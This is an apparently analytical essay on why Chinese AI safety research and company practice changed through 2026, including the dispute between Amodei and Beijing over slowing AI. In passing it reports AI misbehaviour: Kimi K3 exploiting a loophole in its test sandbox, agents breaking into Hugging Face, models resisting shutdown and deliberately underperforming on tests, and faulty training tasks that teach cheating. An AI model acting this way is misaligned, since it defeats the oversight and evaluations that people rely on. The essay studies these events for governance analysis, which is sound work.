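Chinese companies kept making voluntary promises after Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments and 17 companies signed the industry alliance's version in December 2024. The industry repeated the alliance's promises in Shanghai in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name and put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek didn't sign this time. Thirteen companies made separate promises about AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI.

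The Chinese signatories failed to fulfil the Seoul commitments, but this was not unusual, since AI Frontiers called compliance patchy in the rest of the world too.

Disclosure was just as poor. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch day. The period includes a time when few developers anywhere published such tests, and companies may have tested models in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does. But outsiders who wanted safety results for most of these models would have had to run their own tests.

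Chinese AI companies changed their practices in the autumn of 2026. According to Thorbecke, Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside body to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released the weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest model closed.

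These are better evidence than signatures, because each required the company to give something up. They also show how little an outsider can learn from a signature. DeepSeek skipped the second round of promises but then commissioned a test for the kind of danger Yao warns about. Zhipu signed early and repeatedly, yet it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The Beijing statement that its chief executive signed forbids AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist, says that making self-improving AI safe will require international cooperation, but Zhipu may not wait for that cooperation.

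CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, so the ten researchers ByteDance is recruiting would be a large addition. They say Chinese laboratories put too few people on fixing the simulated tasks used to train models, partly because companies think slowing down would be too damaging. Faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat. Two-thirds of the training tasks that the electronics company Xiaomi released for one model leaked information through the records of past changes to the code. An engineer could do useful safety work by fixing those leaks without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

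### What else could explain the change?

Each possible cause should have left a different pattern.

| Possible cause | When | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scientists' warnings | Occasional from 2020, frequent from 2023 | Growth that begins among their students and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | More safety research in many countries at once |
| Publication incentives | As the subject becomes fashionable | More papers, but little change in products |
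| Government priorities | July 2024, then September 2026 | Work that follows official documents, much of it on content and data |
| Stronger Chinese models | From January 2025 | Companies that act when their own models become dangerous |
| Incidents with AI agents | Early 2026, then July 2026 | New tests for hacking and loss of control soon afterwards |
| Company leaders' warnings | Autumn 2026 | Changes at those leaders' companies first |

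The number of papers shows no clear jump after any particular event. It grew fast enough to double about every 13 months between early 2024 and June 2025, and about every 15 months from then until April 2026. There are only three measurements, so there could have been a jump between them. But one would expect steady growth if the subject were spreading by itself, as fashionable research topics do, or if several causes were contributing.

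ChatGPT is the hardest of these causes to separate from the messengers, because it probably affected them too. Yao raised AI safety only occasionally before its release and often afterwards. If ChatGPT also alarmed younger researchers, their interest would have risen as he spoke more, even if none of them had heard him. Concordia AI's first count starts about a year after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether Yao's earlier warnings had any effect. In a 2021 paper, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues complained that Chinese academia and industry paid little attention to AGI safety, which suggests that those warnings had little effect.

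Publication incentives explain the period up to September 2026 well. Chinese researchers produced more and more papers, while the leading companies published safety results for very few of their models. A doctoral student needs a topic that reviewers consider new, and since about 2023, testing whether a language model deceives people has provided one. The same pattern could arise if professors had become worried and companies hadn't. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether researchers keep working on safety after it stops being an easy way to get published.

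Government priorities fit the companies' promises better than they fit the papers. The 17 companies signed five months after the Third Plenum, at the request of a ministry-backed alliance. But officials are interested in far more than frontier risk. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026 to deal with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that AGI could escape control but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Lee thinks Chinese companies worry most about breaking the rules on political content, which could endanger their business.

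Government priorities and senior scientists aren't really separate explanations, though. Zhou Bowen chairs a new AI safety group within TC260, one of China's most important standards bodies. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", and a few days later TC260 named the safety of AI agents as one of its priorities for the year. If an engineer then tests an agent because a standard requires it, Zhou's warning may have contributed to that test without persuading the engineer.

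Incidents with AI agents best explain the changes at companies in late 2026. DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot all did something about escape or hacking within about four months of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Moonshot had a more direct reason to act. The October column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the company's Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in the isolated environment where a security firm was testing it. Moonshot then limited the next version's ability to attack computer systems. TC260 also published a long study of the threats from AI agents, which *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* calls comprehensive.

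But agent incidents can't explain all of the change, because the July break-in happened three months after the count of 57 papers, and the 13 companies had made their promises about agents before OpenClaw became a craze in China that spring. The incidents may have mattered mainly because Chinese companies already had people who knew how to run the tests.

Stronger models would produce almost the same timing, since only a capable agent can break out of anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China pushed AI development harder and also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also links risk to capability. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their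 pace" to "also feel the risks", which a Huawei engineer could hear as a reason to work faster.

Liang Wenfeng has given a plainer warning, in a DeepSeek paper he co-authored, that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". He has two advantages over Yao as a messenger to machine learning engineers: he runs a laboratory they admire, and his warning appears in a technical paper about systems his own company builds. But the warning came too late to explain most of the growth in papers, and at DeepSeek he can tell employees what to test without having to persuade them. His employees may also have different fears. One DeepSeek researcher's viral essay, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), was mostly about losing his craft to AI and about a few companies controlling the technology.

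Western warnings also reach Chinese readers directly. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese versions of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI soon escapes human control, and of a long essay on AI's dangers by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Editors cut passages about China or the Communist Party, but a major financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, co-wrote "AI 2027". A Chinese researcher who became worried in 2025 might therefore have got the idea from a rationalist, possibly without knowing it.

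The senior scientists may have contributed to these changes, but the timing can be explained without them. They probably helped most by making the subject respectable early, so that students and funders were ready when the incidents came. If Yao, Zhang and Xue had said nothing, China would probably still have more safety papers now than in 2023, and its companies would still have noticed the break-in at Hugging Face. It's harder to guess whether the number of research groups would have grown from 11 to 28, since professors run so many of them.

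### How to test for a messenger effect

A survey experiment could measure how much a messenger's name affects researchers' agreement with a warning, which the historical record can't show. Researchers in China would all read the same short warning in Chinese, but they would be randomly divided into four groups. One group would see it attributed to Yao, one to a Western academic, one to a rationalist writer and one to nobody. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, including how much they have heard about ChatGPT and what their employers want. Any difference in agreement larger than chance would produce would then be due to the name.

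The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 30 per cent of researchers agree with the anonymous text, and the experimenters want to be able to detect a rise to 40 per cent when it carries Yao's name. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number in each group is then:

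n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk, the 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance, and 0.35 is the average of the two rates of agreement. Four groups would need about 1,424 people. The roughly 300 researchers in China who answered the London survey would be too few to fill one group. About 4 per cent of everyone invited to that survey gave usable answers. If Chinese researchers replied at that rate, the experimenters would have to write to some 33,000 of them.

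Those numbers are also a minimum. If the experimenters compared each of the three names with the anonymous text, they would have three chances of a false positive, and the simplest correction for that raises the requirement to about 475 people in each group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30 to 35 per cent, takes almost 1,400 people in each group even without the correction.

Recruiting people at a safety conference would be cheaper but would spoil the result, because people who are already very worried have less room to be persuaded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. A before-and-after survey also can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the speech, since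 everyone in the room hears the same person give the same speech.

The experimenters would also have to be careful about style. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts. Machine learning researchers preferred material written for people like them, which was usually more technical, less philosophical and written by other machine learning researchers. The experiment could therefore test a technical and a philosophical version of the warning under every name, which would double the number of groups to eight. If the technical version did better whichever name was on it, the rationalists' main problem would have been the way they wrote.

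False attributions would be unethical and, with someone as prominent as Yao, easy to expose. The experimenters could get all three people to endorse the text first and then show each group only one name. They would also have to promise anonymity convincingly, because a Chinese researcher might hesitate to disagree with a scientist whom Xi Jinping has praised. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire takes little effort, so a better measure would be whether participants open a technical reading list offered at the end, or whether their papers over the next two years concern safety.

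The experimenters would need to repeat the study with American researchers to find out whether rationalist writers are especially unpersuasive in China, because Yudkowsky's name might lower agreement by the same amount in both countries.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that Yao's past speeches caused any of the growth since 2023. To test that, someone could compare the share of dissertations on AI safety in his programmes at Tsinghua with the share in similar programmes elsewhere, before and after he began to speak about AI safety often. A faster rise at Tsinghua would be the first real sign that he influenced researchers, though he could have done so as a dean, by hiring supervisors who work on safety, rather than through his speeches.

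## Do state limits and US-China rivalry weaken the warnings?

Unlike respondents to an anonymous survey, Yao and his colleagues speak under their own names, in a country that punishes some kinds of speech. Their warnings would mean less if they were repeating an official line or trying to impress foreigners. US-China rivalry could also weaken the warnings, because Chinese researchers may come to see talk of AI catastrophe as an American tactic.

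### What a scientist can safely say

In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway. She later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand state control. According to Wang, the authorities quickly deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Yao, who works at the same university, has warned of human extinction, but Xi praised him.

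The difference is probably that Lao criticised the state's own use of technology, while a warning about loss of control accuses no official. The government can respond to such a warning by supervising companies more closely, which it often wants to do anyway. Yao's freedom to talk about extinction therefore doesn't mean he could safely criticise police or military uses of AI, and silence about them wouldn't mean he approves.

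The government has also moved closer to the scientists' position. In September 2024, regulators used an AI safety framework to describe a loss of control for the first time, The Straits Times reported. They wrote that they couldn't rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Yao and others had declared copying and power seeking red lines six months earlier. In September 2025, regulators added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival. In July 2026, Xi said at WAIC that AI should "always remain under human control".

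Yao, Zhang and Zeng had all signed warnings about extinction or loss of control before the first of these documents appeared, so those warnings can't have copied its language. That argument wouldn't apply to a scientist who first gave such a warning in late 2026.

### Prestige abroad and rules at home

Some speakers may want to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists. Spending money on the problem is one sign that they take it seriously, but it also matters what the money funds. Zhou Bowen describes SafeWork, a line of research, as his main effort to build AI that is safe from the start. Logogram found that SafeWork's key model, SafeWork-R1, wasn't trained in an obviously different way from other leading models. Much of the other SafeWork research was on topics such as hallucinations and the efficient use of computing power. Zhou's laboratory does serious safety work elsewhere, particularly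 in testing models for dangerous abilities, so this is a reason to doubt his description of SafeWork, but not the laboratory's safety work as a whole.

The state may have its own reasons for supporting safety bodies. CnAISDA has an English-only website and seems designed at least partly to win China a place in international discussions. But a government that cared only about its image abroad would have little reason to impose safety rules on its own companies. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines are better evidence of official concern than a speech at the United Nations, though officials might have written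 much the same rules if they worried only about ordinary failures, such as agents deleting customers' files.

Logogram rejects the charge that the scientists are performing for foreigners, because most of the warnings it collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and nobody promoted them in English. If the warnings were propaganda meant to reassure the West, they were very poorly designed for that purpose and would mainly have affected Chinese public opinion.

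That argument is strong for the three men Logogram studied: Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. It is weaker for Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue, because many of their best-known warnings were joint statements with Westerners or speeches at international conferences. Zhang Ya-Qin's long Chinese essay of June 2024 is closer to the kind of evidence the argument relies on, and it also brings up red lines.

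An insincere warning could still persuade someone. A messenger effect depends on whether researchers think the speaker means it, and they may misjudge this or not care. Sincerity matters more to foreigners who want to predict what China will do.

### How to overread a promising signal

Nearly all of the 13 entries in MIRI's memo of "promising signals" from China come from diplomacy, international conferences, joint statements or English-language outlets. By Logogram's reasoning, these are the statements most likely to be for show. The clearest exception is a framework that the standards body TC260 published in September 2026. It describes a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and says this process might exceed human control. It also covers reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests.

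Short quotations also lose their context. MIRI quotes Xi's call at WAIC to keep AI under human control. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that in the same part of the speech, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI or putting one country's security above that of others. He most likely meant American limits on technology exports. Xi was therefore offering cooperation while objecting to a policy that many American advocates of AI safety support. Someone who read only the part MIRI quotes might expect an agreement to be much easier than it is.

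MIRI updated the memo on 13 October 2026, a month after Beijing responded angrily to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, but didn't mention the episode. The memo quotes Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar and vice dean of Xue's institute, who argued in April 2025 that the two countries should rebuild trust to address existential risks. Xiao also took part in the September 2026 response, telling a Chinese state newspaper that Amodei was protecting his company from competition, but the memo includes only the earlier statement. Xiao may well have been sincere both times, since a person can want a treaty and also distrust the head of Anthropic.

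The China Media Project, a research group, gave a similar warning in 2025 about "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. Its example was the pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed in December 2024. It criticised both Sheehan and Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The criticism fits Clark better, because his sentence treats a whole country as having one opinion, while Sheehan checks what *anquan* means from context.

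The memo refutes the claim that nobody in the Chinese government takes loss of control seriously, since a single official document is enough to disprove it. It can't show that Beijing would accept slower development, and no Chinese leader promises that in the statements it quotes.

### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models (Amodei, 2026). AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

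He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

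Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He urged Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines from China and to act against smugglers, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that his measures, if governments and companies carried them out well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. The quotation comes from *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in Global Times, the state newspaper that led the attack on him.

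In an editorial, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", using the idea of runaway AI against Amodei instead of mocking it.

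The Foreign Ministry's reply defended China against the charge of being dangerous, and it doesn't show that the ministry thinks AI itself is safe. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance. Lee described the ministry as dismissing Amodei's proposed slowdown as fearmongering, but Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) explains that Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. The Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also summarises him as objecting to a warning about Chinese AI.

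Even Amodei's Chinese critics sometimes accepted the danger. Liu Shaoshan, who runs research on AI-controlled robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies profit from portraying AI as mysterious and dangerous. He argued that a company that seems to hold the future of civilisation in its hands becomes "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation. But he doubted the speaker more than the warning, and said that long-term risks deserved serious attention.

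### Why this doesn't test the messenger

Amodei and Yao both warned about loss of control, but Amodei added a request that would hurt the audience. Beijing's different reactions to them therefore don't show that it accepts such warnings from Chinese scientists and rejects them from Americans.

| Speaker | Warned of losing control of AI? | Asked for slower development? | Asked for limits on China? | Response in China |
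|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Huang, signing the 2023 pause letter | Yes | Yes | No | Both kept prominent positions |
| Hinton in Shanghai, 2025 | Yes | No | No | An ovation and meetings with officials |
| Xi at WAIC, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Official policy |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attacks from state media and the Foreign Ministry |

Hinton is foreign too, and officials welcomed him. Zeng and Huang endorsed a pause, but Chinese models were further behind then, and the letter was unlikely to affect Chinese laboratories. The table includes no Chinese scientist who asked for limits on China, and it is hard to imagine one doing so. Without such a case, or an American executive who asked for a slowdown and opposed the chip controls, the comparison can't separate the effect of Amodei's identity from the effect of his demands.

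Amodei's known support for export controls is a further complication. When he gave an interview to the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, some WeChat accounts published full translations, including his views on the controls. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* notes that its interviewer hadn't expected the conversation to circulate in China. Many Chinese readers therefore knew in 2026 that he wanted to keep chips from them. If they would have rejected his essay even without the passages on China, that would be a messenger effect, but one due as much to his politics as to his nationality.

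Many Americans distrusted him as well. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Global Times quoted such critics at length and noted that the essay appeared a day after Anthropic disclosed plans for a share sale that could value the company at about $2 trillion. A study of Chinese distrust would have to subtract the distrust that any AI executive in this position would face at home.

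A slowdown also affects countries differently depending on who is ahead. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is behind an American one but improving fast enough to catch up in four years. If both halve their speed, catching up will take eight. Limits on chips could slow the Chinese laboratory further and keep it from ever catching up. DoNews' *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己"，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a column on a Chinese technology site, argued more harshly that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for whoever is chasing. A Chinese engineer could fully accept the warnings about the danger and still reject Amodei's plan for this reason.

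### An engineer says goodbye to his craft

The DoNews columnist was writing about an essay by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, which appeared on WeChat two days after Amodei's. Its title means "I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday". Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations quickly on a chip, and he had just written the main one for DeepSeek's V4.1. *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, by 龙, reprints the essay and reports that it drew well over 100,000 reads and reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

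Liu thought AI would probably write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year. His own work was bringing that closer, because better kernels let DeepSeek train better models. He kept going partly because he loved the work and partly because he thought stopping would achieve nothing, since other companies' models would replace him even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training. Amodei similarly says that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he runs one of the companies and can try to negotiate with the others, an option Liu didn't think he had.

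He imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI frees people from scarcity. In the other, named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies control the best AI and everyone else gets a weak version. He didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share the technology. He said letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be, to put it dramatically, as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He stayed at DeepSeek because it released its models openly.

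Liu wondered whether AI would soon be able to improve itself. He feared that people would use it to gain power over others, but he didn't describe it escaping human control. Yao's call for provable guarantees wouldn't address Liu's fear, because an AI that perfectly obeyed Anthropic would still give Anthropic that power. Liu also had more ordinary worries, such as students who let AI do their programming assignments and never learn to design a system.

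Chinese outlets interpreted the essay differently. The DoNews columnist described it as a rebuke to Amodei's slowdown proposal, which Liu never mentions. In *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (Yicai Global, 2026), state-owned Yicai presented it mainly as a story about jobs. Liu published a clarification the next day. He said he hadn't meant to stress unemployment or the contrast between DeepSeek and Anthropic, and had mostly wanted to say goodbye to the days when he wrote kernels by hand.

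Irene Zhang gives the political passages more weight. The public response supports her reading of the mood, though it does not show what Liu intended. Comments on Zhihu and the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote) were overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Zhang argues that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to think those researchers act out of hostility to China. She says Chinese technologists had grown up thinking they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, so the apparent hostility made them furious.

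These commenters are self-selected, and many may never have trained a model. Still, their comments are more direct evidence of how Chinese technical people judge a foreign messenger than anything in the official statements. They also suggest that this distrust could spread. Someone who concludes that Amodei exaggerates the danger to hold China back can explain the next warning from any American laboratory the same way, even if it comes with no request about chips.

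Zhang also describes a conversation at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, before the essay appeared. She told a Chinese attendee who reads research papers and works closely with researchers that Amodei simply believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. The attendee was baffled and found the idea almost too simple to be the real motive. If that reaction is common, American messengers can't repair their reputation just by explaining their motives more clearly, because listeners will suspect that even a sincere explanation hides the real one.

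### Chinese scientists on shared platforms

Distrust of Americans could make Yao, Zhang and Xue more valuable as messengers, because they can tell a Chinese engineer that AI might escape control without asking anyone to withhold chips from the engineer's employer. The US and Chinese governments also need go-betweens. In May 2026 they agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", and in September they planned talks on frontier risks ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi.

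Xiao Qian's two statements come closest to an example of this. Xiao argued for trust to international readers and later criticised Amodei to Chinese readers. That criticism makes it harder to call Xiao a mouthpiece for Americans, and might give more weight to a later warning about existential risk. But Global Times wanted an expert to comment on Anthropic's motives, and Xiao's remarks there were about competition from Chinese open-source models, not danger.

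Rivalry could also expose these scientists to the charge of repeating a foreign agenda. They have repeatedly signed statements with Westerners, including the Beijing statement, which demanded that access to global markets depend on an international audit. A hostile writer could easily present that as help for Washington. But the coverage of Amodei's essay contains no clear case of anyone making this charge. Global Times and its experts criticized American executives and companies. Colleagues could also make the accusation privately, when deciding on a grant or a promotion, and outsiders would not hear of it.

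A forum on AI governance in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 shows the pressure on what Chinese experts propose, though not necessarily on what they fear. Two days earlier, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had published new essays on slowing down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the experts' response. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not a handful of chief executives. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety requirements.

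Gao nevertheless accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are close to the dangers he and his co-authors described in their 2021 paper. He therefore shared some of the Americans' concerns, though he rejected their remedy. Xue, who chaired the panel, was more cautious. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. That supports Amodei's case for outside evaluators, but in this account Xue didn't endorse a slowdown.

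One objection in September was that Anthropic wasn't slowing down itself. By the time of the Hong Kong forum, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Altman said OpenAI had also slowed internal work. Gao and Gong still said no, so hypocrisy probably wasn't their main objection. They may oppose slowing down no matter who proposes it.

Readers who relied on the state news agency might not have known there was an argument. Its report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), describes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary praising cooperation and responsible development, but doesn't mention Gao, Gong or Xue.

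Chinese scientists may also have less political room to warn about AI when Beijing thinks China is behind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong Beijing thinks the country's technology and economy are. If they are right, a wider American lead could push Beijing towards growth and make it harder for Yao to ask for caution. Amodei's chip controls would then undermine the Chinese scientists best placed to support his third step, an agreement between governments. He could reply that Beijing would never accept such an agreement unless China was behind.

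### Is the debate quiet because people agree?

Wang's article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives a different reason to be careful when interpreting Chinese opinion. It mainly argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang thinks such figures shouldn't be taken at face value, because censors remove some criticism before people see it. They have deleted articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

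The claim is strongest for organisations. In the United States, unions, parents, environmental groups and digital rights lawyers all put pressure on AI companies. Wang argues that Xi's government has dismantled the groups that might do this in China, so people can complain about scams or lost jobs but can't easily organise. The state restricts even wealthy executives. The authorities barred leaders of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta.

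State limits are a weaker explanation of what individuals think. The Peking University and Tsinghua students who answered the 2024 survey on forums closed to outsiders were also very optimistic about AI, which suggests that much of the enthusiasm is real. Criticism of AI sometimes spreads widely too. Liu's essay described a bleak future, and state-owned media covered it sympathetically. Gao and Xue could disagree in public, and eminent scientists have argued about AGI for years.

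But Liu's essay also contains a small example of what Wang describes. In the version Zhang translated, Liu breaks off his account of communism because he is worried about the censors. The Chinese reprint lacks that aside, and has asterisks inside Hitler's name and the word for the atomic bomb, a common way of getting past automatic filters. Liu could publish his fear of American companies with little trouble, but an essay expressing the same fear about the Chinese state would probably have been taken down.

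Wang offers examples but doesn't measure how often censors remove posts about losing control of AI. Someone could collect many such posts as they appear, check which disappear, and compare them with posts on surveillance and jobs. If warnings about losing control of AI survived as often as harmless technical posts, researchers' silence about the subject would more likely mean lack of interest.

Besides censorship, a lack of political outlets might keep a worried researcher quiet. In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic researchers, one of whom had resigned, frightened many Americans and led members of Congress to call for new rules. A DeepSeek engineer whom Yao had convinced would have no independent campaign to join or opposition politician to call. The engineer might change research topics, raise the matter with a manager, or do nothing visible outside the company.
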